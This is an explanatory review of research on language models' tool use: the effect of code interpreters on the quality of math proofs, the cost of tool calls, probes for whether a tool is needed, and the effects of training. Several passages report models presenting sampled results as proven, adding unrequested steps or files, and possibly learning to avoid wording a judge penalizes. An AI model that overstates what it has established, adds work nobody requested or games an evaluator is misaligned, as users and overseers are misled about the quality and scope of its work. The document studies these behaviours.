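Given a code interpreter, the model first noted that the expression equals 1 when only one variable is above zero and 0.8 when all four are equal. It then found 2/3 at a = 2 with a tool call. In another call, it tried other patterns and random values, found nothing smaller, and declared 2/3 the minimum. The answer is right, but sampling can't rule out a smaller value at a point the model didn't try.

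Without the interpreter, the same model used Lagrange multipliers and then checked the boundary, where at least one variable is zero. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues present this as the sound solution, but the shortened version they print considers only the critical point where all four variables are equal, so it isn't a complete proof either.

Neither solution took the direct route. For b ≥ 0, b³ + 4 is at least 3b², which gives

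1/(b³ + 4) = 1/4 − b³/(4(b³ + 4)) ≥ 1/4 − b/12.

Multiplying by a and treating the other three terms the same way shows that the expression is at least 1 − (a + c)(b + d)/12. Since a + c and b + d add up to 4, their product is at most 4, so the minimum is 1 − 4/12 = 2/3. The model did not find this proof with or without the tool.

### More right answers, weaker arguments

To measure the fault, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. GPT-5 picked them out of 3,472 candidates. The researchers gave 1,000 of the problems to seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with and without a code interpreter, and used four measures:

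- **Accuracy** is the share of right final answers.
- **Missing steps** is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks.
- **Step score** comes from a small model trained to detect wrong steps in mathematical solutions.
- **Comparisons won** is how often GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred one of the model's two solutions to the other.

The last three measures cover only solutions with right answers.

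| Model | Accuracy: without → with | Missing steps: without → with | Step score: without → with | Comparisons won without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 93.0% → 88.9% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 88.6% → 85.9% | 54.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 73.6% → 67.9% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 57.5% → 50.2% | 56.0% |
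| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 65.0% → 68.5% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 81.5% → 78.8% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 77.9% → 57.8% | 41.3% |
| Average | 37.8% → 43.3% | 46.2% → 48.8% | 76.7% → 71.1% | 52.4% |

On average, the interpreter raised accuracy by 5.5 points and made the reasoning somewhat worse on every measure. But o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 account for more than four-fifths of the gain in accuracy, and they are also the only two models whose solutions the judge rated at least as highly with the tool as without it. The other five gained only 1.3 points on average, and their solutions with the tool lost about 55% of the comparisons. Some of those losses could be due to chance. For example, GPT-4.1 solved only about 250 problems in either condition, too few to distinguish its 54.4% loss rate from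 an even split.

The increase in missing steps may partly reflect harder problems. o4-mini solved 193 more problems with the interpreter than without it. If the averages include those problems, they cover harder material, where a model may leave out more steps even without a tool.

### The number of calls and the kinds of error

For most of the models, reasoning got worse on all three measures as the number of tool calls rose from 0–3 to 4–7 and 8–11. Harder problems could explain part of this decline, but they less easily explain the judge's comparisons, because both solutions in each pair answer the same problem.

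Code length had no clear relationship with missing reasoning steps. Across the models, the correlation between the average number of lines per code block and the share of missing steps ranged from −0.09 to 0.22, and none was statistically significant. A long program, like the sixty-line SymPy script that solved the triangle problem in the first section, isn't in itself a sign of weak reasoning.

GPT-5 also labelled the errors in pairs of solutions that both reached the right answer. With the interpreter, unjustified leaps in logic became more common in all seven models, by 3.1 points on average, and unproven assumptions became more common in six, by 3.4. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also report fewer algebra and arithmetic errors. The average did fall, but these errors decreased in four models and rose slightly in the other three.

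Some of the change occurred without tool calls. GPT-4.1-mini ran code on only 16.4% of the problems. If the judge had preferred the unaided solution on all of those problems and split the rest evenly, the unaided solutions would have won 58.2% of the comparisons, slightly less than the actual 58.6%. Chance may explain part of that result, but the result also fits the earlier evidence that a model can get worse when a tool is merely available.

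### Reading the most suspicious solutions

The researchers also read some solutions themselves. For each model, they took correct answers where the judge preferred the unaided solution and the step score indicated an error, and picked the ten with the most missing steps. They found tool-induced myopia in 38 of these 70 solutions (54.3%). The rate among all correct solutions is probably much lower, because they chose the cases most likely to show it.

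In one of the 70, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that two of the products add up to the third. It ran a script that tried all the pairings for each starting number n up to some limit and found solutions at n = 1, 2 and 6. The model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions." One more line of algebra would have completed the proof. The largest possible product is (n + 4)(n + 5), and the other two products add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), which exceeds the largest product whenever n is above 6. Only n = 1 to 6 can therefore work, and the script had presumably checked all six.

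In another case, o4-mini had to find the most cells of a 7 × 7 board that a chess piece can visit without repeating one, starting in the top-left corner. The piece moves like a king but can't stay in the same column. The model gave the right answer, 43, but supported it with an unexplained counting argument and a reference to a computer search. It had already written down the fact it needed, that every move changes the column by one. This means the piece alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns have only 21 cells, so the piece can visit at most 21 cells there and 22 in the odd columns. It can reach all 43 by zigzagging down columns 1 and 2, up columns 3 and 4, and down columns 5 and 6, then ending in column 7.

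### How far to trust a model as judge

GPT-5 selected the problems, compared the solutions, counted the missing steps and labelled the errors, and it was also one of the models tested. As precautions, the researchers showed each pair of solutions in random order and checked by hand how well GPT-5 selected problems. But the instructions for the comparisons count an "unoriginal" strategy as an error, so a correct brute-force search could lose even if it had no gaps.

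The count of missing steps has a similar weakness, as the researchers acknowledge. A model gets a worse score if its solution is valid but shorter than the reference or different from it. Even without tools, correct solutions lacked 46% of the reference steps on average, so most missing steps have nothing to do with tools. The step scores are also hard to interpret, because GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.0% and the much stronger GPT-5 only 57.5%. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that the models used to score steps have trouble with long chains of reasoning.

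All three measures of reasoning got worse on average, which is stronger evidence than a decline in any one of them. The leaps in logic and the solutions that the researchers read also suggest that the reasoning got worse. Together, these findings make it likely that the interpreter weakened the written arguments, but they don't reliably show by how much.

### When only the answer matters

A user who needs only the number 2/3 is no worse off if the model found it by sampling. Judged by correct answers alone, the interpreter helped, since average accuracy rose. A search can also be a full proof if it covers every case, as the search for the six integers would have done if it had included a bound on n.

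The missing argument matters more when the search covers only some of the cases. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A model that tests only the first forty values will wrongly claim that the formula always gives primes, and a user who sees only the conclusion can't tell this claim from a proven one. If the task is to write a proof or explain a method, a correct number without an argument fails the task.

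### Two remedies

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the fault in GPT-4.1. First, they added a sentence instructing the model to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically. Second, they tried preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse solutions. They used the added sentence to produce the better solution in each pair, then made the worse one by having GPT-4.1 rewrite part of the better one to rely on the code's output and skip steps.

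| GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Comparisons won against the unaided version | Missing steps | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | 27.0% | 45.6% | 49.9% | 85.9% |
| Interpreter and added sentence | 25.1% | 52.7% | 49.4% | 82.9% |
| Interpreter and preference training | 27.6% | 58.2% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

With the added sentence, the judge rated the solutions better, but most of the accuracy gained from the interpreter disappeared. Without the interpreter, GPT-4.1 scored 24.6%. Preference training also improved the judge's ratings, and it kept the accuracy. Accuracy rose by a further 0.6 points, but that is six problems and may be chance.

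Both remedies lowered the step score. The instructions for the rewritten solutions also recommended phrases such as "the computation suggests", so the trained model may have learned partly to avoid wording that the judge penalizes.

### Why a late tool call is expensive

*Beyond Accuracy* proposes a way to measure the computing time that tool calls add. While a model writes, the server stores intermediate results for all the text so far. During a tool call it may discard them, and the model then has to process the whole text again before it can continue. *Beyond Accuracy* expresses the cost of each turn in units of one token read:

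cost of a turn = L + γ × L × G

Here L is the length of the text at the start of the turn, and G is the number of tokens the model generates. The constant γ (gamma) accounts for the extra computation needed to generate each new token when the text before it is longer. It depends on the model and the hardware, and is 0.002 for Qwen3-32B.

Suppose this model gets a 500-token problem and writes a 4,000-token solution. The cost is 500 + 0.002 × 500 × 4,000 = 4,500. If those 4,000 tokens end with a tool call to check the answer, and the tool returns 100 tokens, the model has to read all 4,600 tokens before writing a 200-token closing statement. This second turn costs 4,600 + 0.002 × 4,600 × 200 = 6,440, which raises the total to 10,940. If the model instead makes a 200-token call at the start and writes its 4,000 tokens afterwards, the total is 7,900. The model writes 4,200 tokens in both cases,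 but it rereads far more text when the call comes late.

The formula exaggerates the relative cost of a late check because it ignores how the text grows as the model writes. If we count that growth, the solution without a call comes to 20,500 and the check adds 6,480, an increase of 32% instead of 143%. The check adds much less if the server keeps its stored results during the call.

In a test with 256 simultaneous requests to DeepSeek-V3.2, the measure had a correlation of 0.93 with the time the model spent generating text, compared with 0.63 for a plain token count. Neither the measure nor the generation time includes running the tools.

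### Four patterns of waste

*Beyond Accuracy* identifies four inefficient patterns in records from thirteen open-weight models. It reports each pattern's frequency and extra cost in a setting where that pattern was especially clear, so the figures don't describe models in general.

| Pattern | Model and test | Share of runs | Cost compared with other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming an answer already reached | Qwen3-235B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 81% | 1.77 times |
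| Mixing several kinds of tool | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, general questions | 59% | 2.42 times |
| Calls that return nothing or an error | Qwen2.5-72B, AIME 2024 | 33% | 2.15 times |
| Calls in the wrong format | Tongyi-DeepResearch, factual questions | 100% | no runs to compare |

Using a tool to confirm an answer is the pattern closest to overuse. In one AIME problem, Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10 and wins a prize if at least two match four numbers drawn at random. The task is to find the chance that she matched all four, given that she won. Qwen3-235B-Thinking counted 90 + 24 + 1 = 115 winning draws, of which one matches all four, and correctly concluded that the chance is 1/115. It rechecked the counts by hand and tried a smaller version of the problem. Then it wrote a Python program that calculated the same counts with the same formulas. The program could have caught an arithmetic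 error, but it would have repeated any misunderstanding of the lottery's rules.

The published breakdown doesn't give the number of wrong answers that such checks corrected, so it can't show whether the checks were worth running. The models may also have run them because they were instructed to. For the test with general questions, the prompt required models to verify all calculations with Python before answering. If the prompt for mathematics was similar, the 81% is weak evidence of what the model would do on its own.

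Models that mix tools can make calls that serve no purpose. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus searched the web to find out what organic farming excludes, then wrote a Python program that just printed its findings as a numbered list. On that test it was right 43.6% of the time at an average cost of 27,137, while Qwen2.5-32B was right 47.7% of the time at a cost of 3,813.

The remaining patterns are failures to use a tool properly. On the AIME problem mentioned in the previous section, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a program that didn't print its result. The program would have printed a wrong number anyway, because the model had already made a sign error in its working outside the program. Tongyi-DeepResearch kept calling a tool "search", the name from its training, although the researchers had named it "google_search_tool". It answered only 4.8% of the factual questions correctly.

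### Costlier solutions and harder problems

In most of the models and tests, wrong answers cost more than right ones. Problem difficulty could produce this result even if a solution's cost had no effect on its accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy problems right at a cost of 2,000 each, and 30 of 100 hard problems right at a cost of 10,000 each. Its right answers then cost 4,000 on average and its wrong answers 9,000, even though right and wrong answers cost the same within each group.

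*Beyond Accuracy* therefore also compares solutions within each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Wrong answers still usually cost more than right ones, but the gap varies widely. At the hardest level, wrong answers cost 371% more for GPT-OSS-120B and 17% more for Qwen2.5-72B. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus had no gap at the middle level. This comparison removes only part of the distortion, since problems within a level still differ in difficulty.

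With difficulty held constant, the overall correlation between cost and accuracy was −0.040. This is statistically significant, but cost accounts for less than 0.2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. A few very expensive failures could explain why the average gaps look so much larger. The paper says its results don't show that higher cost causes errors.

Extra cost can also be worthwhile. On AIME 2025, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before answering cost 1.8 times as much as the standard version and scored 80.0%, compared with 63.3%.

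### What Anthropic tells developers

These records come from models released in 2025 or earlier, but Anthropic's advice describes similar behaviour in some newer models. Its *Prompting best practices*, which covers its Claude models up to Fable 5.2, warns that an instruction such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes too many tool calls. Developers often wrote such instructions because earlier models used tools too rarely. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to them, so the guide recommends replacing "you MUST use this tool" with milder wording.

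The guide also says that Claude Opus 4.6 has a strong tendency to hand work to subagents, which are separate model instances that each take on part of a task. It may use them to explore code when a single text search would be faster and sufficient. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer software by creating extra files, adding unnecessary layers of code, or building in flexibility that nobody requested. Anthropic suggests telling the model to make only changes that are requested or clearly needed.

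For most Claude models, Anthropic recommends asking the model to check its answer before finishing, which it says catches errors reliably, especially in coding and mathematics. Claude Opus 5 is an exception because it checks its work without being asked. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, explicit instructions to verify make this model check too much, and removing them saves tokens without reducing quality. The guide also warns that the model may add unrequested steps.

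The guides give no figures for how often any of this happens, and much of their advice concerns software rather than mathematics. The advice may also not apply to every Claude model, and Anthropic tells developers to test any technique described for a particular model before using it with another.

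## Whether models can tell that a tool is unnecessary

A model may make a needless tool call because it has no internal information that the question is easy, or because it has that information but the information doesn't affect what it writes. The call looks the same in both cases, so two research groups examined models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text.

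### How a linear probe works

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read one property from a model's activations, in this case whether the model needs a tool. To train one, researchers have the model answer many questions without tools, and label each question 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds. They also record the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The probe turns these into a probability:

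p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

The h's are activations, the w's are weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the w's and b, so that p is high for questions labelled 1 and low for the rest.

A probe with many weights can memorize its training questions. One of the probes below has 59,392 weights but was trained on only 900 tasks. Researchers therefore penalize large weights and score the probe on questions it wasn't trained on.

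A common score is the *AUROC*, the chance that the probe gives a higher number to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that doesn't. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two tasks that need a tool, and 0.6 and 0.1 to two that don't. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A high score means the activations contain information that predicts the need for a tool, but the model may not use that information.

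### Telling models to use fewer tools

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the When2Tool test from 18 environments, each a family of similar tasks with its own tools. The environments cover calculation, factual knowledge and following a procedure step by step, and each has three difficulty levels. An easy calculation is 20 + 20, and a hard one multiplies numbers in the billions or trillions. An easy history question asks for the year of the first Moon landing, and a hard one asks about a fictional treaty, so the model has to look it up. Without tools, six models averaged 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones.

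Given tools but no advice about when to use them, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, or almost two per task. It could solve about three-quarters of them without tools, and only one of the 15 environments in this part of the test requires two calls for one answer. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on the same tasks, but many of these may have been useful because it could solve only 37% of the tasks without tools.

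Sun and colleagues then told the models that tools are expensive and that they should use them sparingly. In another version, the models also had to reason before acting about whether they needed a tool. The table shows accuracy on 2,250 tasks from all three levels.

| Model (year of release) | No advice | Use tools sparingly | Use sparingly and reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (2025) | 88.2% | 70.2% | 73.2% |
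| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 89.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-14B (2025) | 93.7% | 77.3% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 94.1% | 93.3% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 79.5% | 81.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 83.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

Asking the three smaller Qwen models to limit their tool calls lowered their accuracy by 16 to 19 percentage points. When asked to do so, the Llama models made over a fifth fewer calls and became slightly more accurate.

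Averaged over the six models, the instruction removed 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard task, including many calls that the models needed. For every 100 calls avoided, the models lost about 11 right answers on easy tasks and 32 on hard ones. If avoiding a call is worth 5% as much as a right answer, as assumed earlier, avoiding 100 calls is worth five right answers, which is fewer than the models lost even on easy tasks.

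Both Llama models almost stopped calling tools when they reasoned first. Even without the request for restraint, Llama-3.1-8B made about two calls in total across 2,250 tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B made none. The models wrote that they intended to call a tool without producing a valid call. They failed to follow the function-calling protocol, so the result isn't evidence that they misjudged which tasks needed a tool.

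Models trained to reason at length may be better at acting on their judgment of whether a tool is needed. *From Knowing to Acting* tested two versions of Qwen3-235B on tasks that always require a tool. The standard version recognized the need but failed to act correctly 42.58 percentage points more often than it acted correctly without recognizing the need. In the reasoning version, the difference was 1.96 points.

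### Probe and prefill

Sun and colleagues trained a probe for each model on 900 tasks, using that model's own failures as labels. On the 2,250 test tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 overall and from 0.83 to 0.96 within individual difficulty levels, so the probes did more than recognize the level. Their accuracy was 85% to 89%. But Qwen3-1.7B failed about 77% of When2Tool tasks without tools, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right about 77% of the time for that model.

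The researchers used the probe to steer the model's decisions, a method they call Probe&Prefill:

1. The model processes the prompt as usual, and the software copies its activations at the last token.
2. The probe converts them into a probability that the model needs a tool.
3. The software compares this probability with a threshold, such as 0.5.
4. Below the threshold, it starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question."
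5. The model continues from that sentence, and can still go against it.

The extra steps take less than a millisecond. With a threshold of 0.5, the models made 38% fewer calls on average and lost 1.7 points of accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy: before → after | Tool calls: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% → 88.3% | 2,709 → 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% → 88.5% | 2,118 → 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% → 92.4% | 2,211 → 1,227 |
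| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% → 90.1% | 2,404 → 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% → 69.7% | 3,708 → 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% → 88.3% | 4,377 → 2,871 |

With this method, the models gave three to four fewer right answers for every 100 calls they avoided, compared with 18 fewer when the prompt asked them to use tools sparingly. If losing up to five right answers per 100 calls avoided is acceptable, the method is worth using on average, but not for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost almost 10 points.

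The probe probably contributed little to Llama-3.3-70B's improvement. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 made the software tell the model much more often to answer directly, yet the number of calls fell only from 2,976 to 2,804 and accuracy stayed between 88% and 90%. The model seems to have benefited from either kind of opening sentence. The average loss across the other models is 3.1 points.

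The software can also force the decision by starting the reply with either a tool call or the box for the final answer. This gives full control over whether the Llama models call a tool, but Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to 56.0% at a threshold of 0.5. When the reply starts with the final answer, the model can't reason first, which Fan found greatly hurt performance on hard mathematics problems.

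On tasks that chain three steps, the best threshold for Qwen3-4B cut tool calls by 75% and raised accuracy from 82.1% to 85.3%. The Llama models had been calling tools too rarely on these tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the method increased calls by 35% and raised accuracy from 40.2% to 60.2%.

The labels record whether the model got the answer right, but not which method it used. When the problem is to maximize (x + y)²/(x² + y²), a probe could correctly indicate that the model needs no tool, even if the model works through all the calculus without one. Neither this study nor the one by Cheng and colleagues probed the choice between a short method and a long one.

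### Errors in both directions

Cheng and colleagues gave four models a calculator and 4,000 arithmetic problems, from sums such as 21 + 59 to long chains of operations. Between 26.5% and 54.0% of the models' decisions about whether to call the calculator were wrong by the paper's ten-attempt test of need. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Unnecessary calls | Missed calls | Total mismatch | Called when necessary | Called when unnecessary |
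|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 41.7% | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 26.5% | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 38.5% | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 54.0% | 25% | 31% |

Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator, while Llama-3.2-3B mostly underused it. Llama was slightly more likely to call it on problems where it didn't need help than on problems where it did. A general instruction to make fewer calls would help Qwen but could harm Llama.

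Some of Llama-3.2-3B's missed calls may not have changed whether it answered correctly, because the test is strict and, in Wu and colleagues' experiment, the model often failed to make use of a calculator.

The pattern also depends on the subject. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions where the tool was a search engine, mismatches ranged from 30.8% to 41.8%. Qwen3-8B failed to search when it needed to (17.9%) more often than it searched unnecessarily (13.2%).

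### From internal signal to action

To find out where the mismatches arise, Cheng and colleagues trained two probes on each model. One predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the other predicted whether the model would call it. For each question, they then compared the actual need, the first probe's prediction at the last token and last layer, and the model's action. In most mismatches, the probe correctly predicted whether the tool was needed, but the model acted otherwise. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap. It also appeared on questions where the probe was very confident.

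This result is almost guaranteed if the probe predicts the need for a tool better than the model's behaviour does. When the researchers forced Qwen3-8B to follow the probe on new arithmetic problems, mismatches fell from 41.58% to 9.42%, which is therefore the probe's error rate. Even if the model had also been wrong on every problem the probe got wrong, the probe would have been right in 77% of the model's original mismatches (32.16 of 41.58 percentage points). Any classifier with the same error rate would produce this figure, including one that only looked at the size of the numbers in the question.

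The much cruder rule of never calling the calculator would also have removed most of Qwen3-8B's mismatches. The model needed the calculator on only 14.5% of the problems, so its mismatch would have fallen to 14.5%. The probe helped Llama-3.1-8B much more, reducing its mismatch from 37.83% to 14.75%, while never calling the calculator would have raised it to about 41%.

The researchers also compared the directions of the two probes' weight vectors, which have one weight per activation. In the last layers at the last token, which determine the model's first output token, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine of the angle between them was −0.018 on arithmetic, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This suggests that the need for a tool has little influence on the decision to call one.

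Two directions separated by a large angle can still have similar effects. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found three directions linked to refusing a question in Qwen3-1.7B. They were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet pushing the activations along any one of them turned most wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal.

The evidence about the action is stronger because Cheng and colleagues could change what the model did. They shifted the activations along the action probe's direction on arithmetic problems where the model had made the wrong choice. This suppressed 94.5% of Qwen3-8B's unnecessary calls and all of Llama-3.1-8B's, and it made both models produce every call they had missed. Cheng and colleagues did not run this test on the need probe, since no output directly shows what a model has recognized, and they describe that probe's results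 as correlational.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han et al., 2026) offers an explanation for why calls can be poorly matched to need. In Qwen3-8B, the part of the prompt that shows the format of a tool call makes the model much more likely to make one. With that part alone, the probability of a call was close to 100%. With the full set of instructions, the average probability was 85% for neutral coding requests, compared with 0.4% for requests that used verbs such as "discuss". In prompt pairs selected to show the effect, changing "write" to "discuss" was enough to switch the decision, although neither the verb nor the format is related to whether the model could solve the problem unaided.

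### Asking the model

When Cheng and colleagues asked the models directly whether they needed a tool, the models answered poorly. The researchers scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. On arithmetic, the four models scored between 0.07 and 0.23, while the probes exceeded 0.4 at many layers and positions in most models. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every question in TruthfulQA.

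But once a model had said whether it needed the tool, it usually acted accordingly. Qwen3-8B went against its own answer on only 2.1% of the arithmetic problems. If a model's stated answer is taken as what it knows, most of the errors come from its judgement rather than from failing to act on it. Asking the question also changed whether Qwen3-8B called the tool on 49% of the problems.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Knowing Without Naming*, where they asked models to name words from definitions. The models' stated confidence distinguished failures from successes no better than chance, but signals computed from the models did distinguish them.

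The probe's advantage over asking the model was smaller in When2Tool. At about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B scored 90.4% when the probe guided its decisions, and 87.1% when the guide was the probability it gave to "No" when asked whether it could solve the task without tools.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A probe could predict the need for a tool from how hard a question looks, without any information about the model's own abilities. In When2Tool, hard calculations contain very large numbers, and hard factual questions contain invented names that no model could have seen. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker signal on TruthfulQA than on arithmetic. In Llama-3.1-70B, the need probe scored at least 0.4 at 86% of tested positions on arithmetic and at 40% on TruthfulQA. They suggest that the length and form of an arithmetic expression show how hard it is, while the wording of a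 factual question reveals little about its difficulty.

Sun and colleagues tested this possibility by training a second probe for Qwen3-4B only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At about 0.46 calls per task, the model scored 82.2% with this probe and 84.8% with the original. Detecting difficulty alone therefore gave most of the benefit, and the researchers say they haven't shown that their probe is independent of surface cues. Neither study compared its probe with a classifier that uses only the text of the question.

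Transfer tests give some support to a more general signal. Sun and colleagues applied the When2Tool probe, without retraining, to six sets of questions where the tool was a search engine. Its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.80, compared with 0.64 to 0.84 for probes trained on those sets. They also trained a probe on three of the five single-step environments in a category and got results close to those of the full probe, but they scored it on all five, including the three used for training. A probe that detects general difficulty could also do well on both tests. The signal may also not transfer between very different subjects. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia to predict whether a model would answer correctly. These worked on other sets of factual questions but did worse on mathematical reasoning.

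A better test of self-knowledge is whether a model's own activations predict its weaknesses better than another model's activations do. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) ran this test on models that process images. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, a probe on its own activations had a partial correlation of 0.44 with its accuracy on different kinds of question. Probes on two other models' activations had partial correlations of 0.35 and 0.33 with GLM-4.6V-Flash's accuracy, and chance could explain the difference.

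The answer may vary between models. Kazei trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer correctly, and compared them with the best of several classifiers that used only information about the question. On 784 factual questions, the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models in When2Tool, added about 3 points of accuracy or less. On two other sets of factual questions, the activations of Llama 3.2 3B added 21 to 25 points, two to six times as much as Qwen's did on those sets.

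*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) separated difficulty for students from difficulty for the model by using competition mathematics problems with records of student performance. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for students, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. Classifiers that used only the words in the problem reached 0.25 to 0.47 for the success rate, so the activations did contain some information about the particular model.

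That information became harder to read as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate was 0.58 at the low reasoning setting and 0.40 at the high setting. The probe reads the activations before the model starts writing, so it has to predict the result of reasoning that hasn't happened yet.

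## How training creates and reduces unnecessary tool use

Training can increase or reduce unnecessary tool use by changing the model itself, whereas a probe can steer tool calls without changing the model. In imitation training, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that score well.

### Learning a heavy style from tool-based solutions

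Huang and colleagues used imitation to give a model the benefits of algebra software without having it call the software. They had GPT-4.1-mini attempt 25,000 problems with the 26 SymPy functions and kept the 11,600 solutions that ended in a correct answer. GPT-4.1-mini then rewrote the tool calls as written derivations and merged them into continuous prose. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model from 2024, on these texts and tested it without tools.

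| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.2% | 43.1% |
| AMC, an easier competition | 51.2% | 52.4% |
| MATH-500 | 82.4% | 78.2% |
| GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.1% |

The model improved slightly on the three harder tests and got worse on the two easier ones. The AIME scores are consistent with 7 and 9 correct answers out of 90, so chance could explain that gain. The loss on GSM8K is about 58 questions out of 1,319, which is too many for chance to explain.

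Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to overly detailed solutions on problems that need only a few steps. But they compared the trained model only with the same model before this training, not with one trained on ordinary written solutions to the same problems. Further training can lower a model's scores on tests where it was already strong, whatever the style of the new material.

Their example is the animal-weights problem from the first section. A frog weighs 50 pounds, the same as a beetle and a toad, 10 pounds less than a snake, and 20 pounds more than a bird. The container weighs 20 pounds. Before training, the model worked out each weight from the frog's:

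50 + 50 + 50 + 60 + 30 + 20 = 260.

After training, the model introduced a variable for each animal and wrote F = B, B = G, G = S − 10, S = R + 20 and F = 50. It solved these equations correctly, got 40 pounds for the bird, and answered 270.

In the first section's example, the model got the wrong total because it compared the bird with the snake instead of the frog, not because it used unnecessary variables. If we correct the bird's equation to F = R + 20, the same method gives 30 pounds for the bird and 260 pounds in total. The model misread the comparison when it listed the given facts, before it defined any variables.

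The elaborate style may still have contributed. The problem compares every animal with the frog, but the trained model, in restating the facts, compared each animal with the one before it. This didn't affect the toad, which weighs the same as the frog, but it changed the bird's weight. The model also called the beetle a "blue disgosition", which isn't a word, so the training may have damaged more than its choice of method.

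In another example, the extra steps helped. The task was to find the area inside the square |x| + |y| ≤ √512 but outside a circle of radius 16. The original model took √512 to be 16 and gave a negative area, 256(1 − π). The trained model simplified √512 to 16√2, calculated the square's side as 32, and gave the correct answer, 1,024 − 256π.

### What happens when only the answer counts

Most of these studies use reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and software scores them. Training makes attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. With an *outcome-only reward*, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a right answer gets the same score with ten tool calls as with none.

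Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes in this way, after an initial stage of imitation learning. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool use per AIME problem during training.

The model's accuracy also rose after training, from 60.7% to 92.3% on GSM8K and from 10.4% to 40.0% on AIME 2024, so some of the additional calls may have been useful. Zeng and colleagues consider the increase excessive because the number of calls passed their upper bound for reasonable use, which they based on the largest number of calls in each model's correct answers before reinforcement learning. But a model that has learned to solve harder problems may need more calls than that.

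On the easy questions in GSM8K, training raised the 7B model's average from 1.5 tool calls per question to 2.2. The 32B model's average fell from 1.0 to 0.5, although the reward did not penalize calls. On the harder AIME 2024 questions, the 32B model's average rose from 1.4 to 3.2.

Tool calls can also fall sharply without an explicit penalty. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports that as a model learned to answer questions about images, its calls fell from about 0.63 per example to between 0.10 and 0.12. The paper attributes this drop to the reward, which penalizes superfluous calls only implicitly. A reward based only on outcomes discourages calls that lower accuracy and encourages calls that raise it. It has no effect on calls that don't affect accuracy, so their number can drift up or down.

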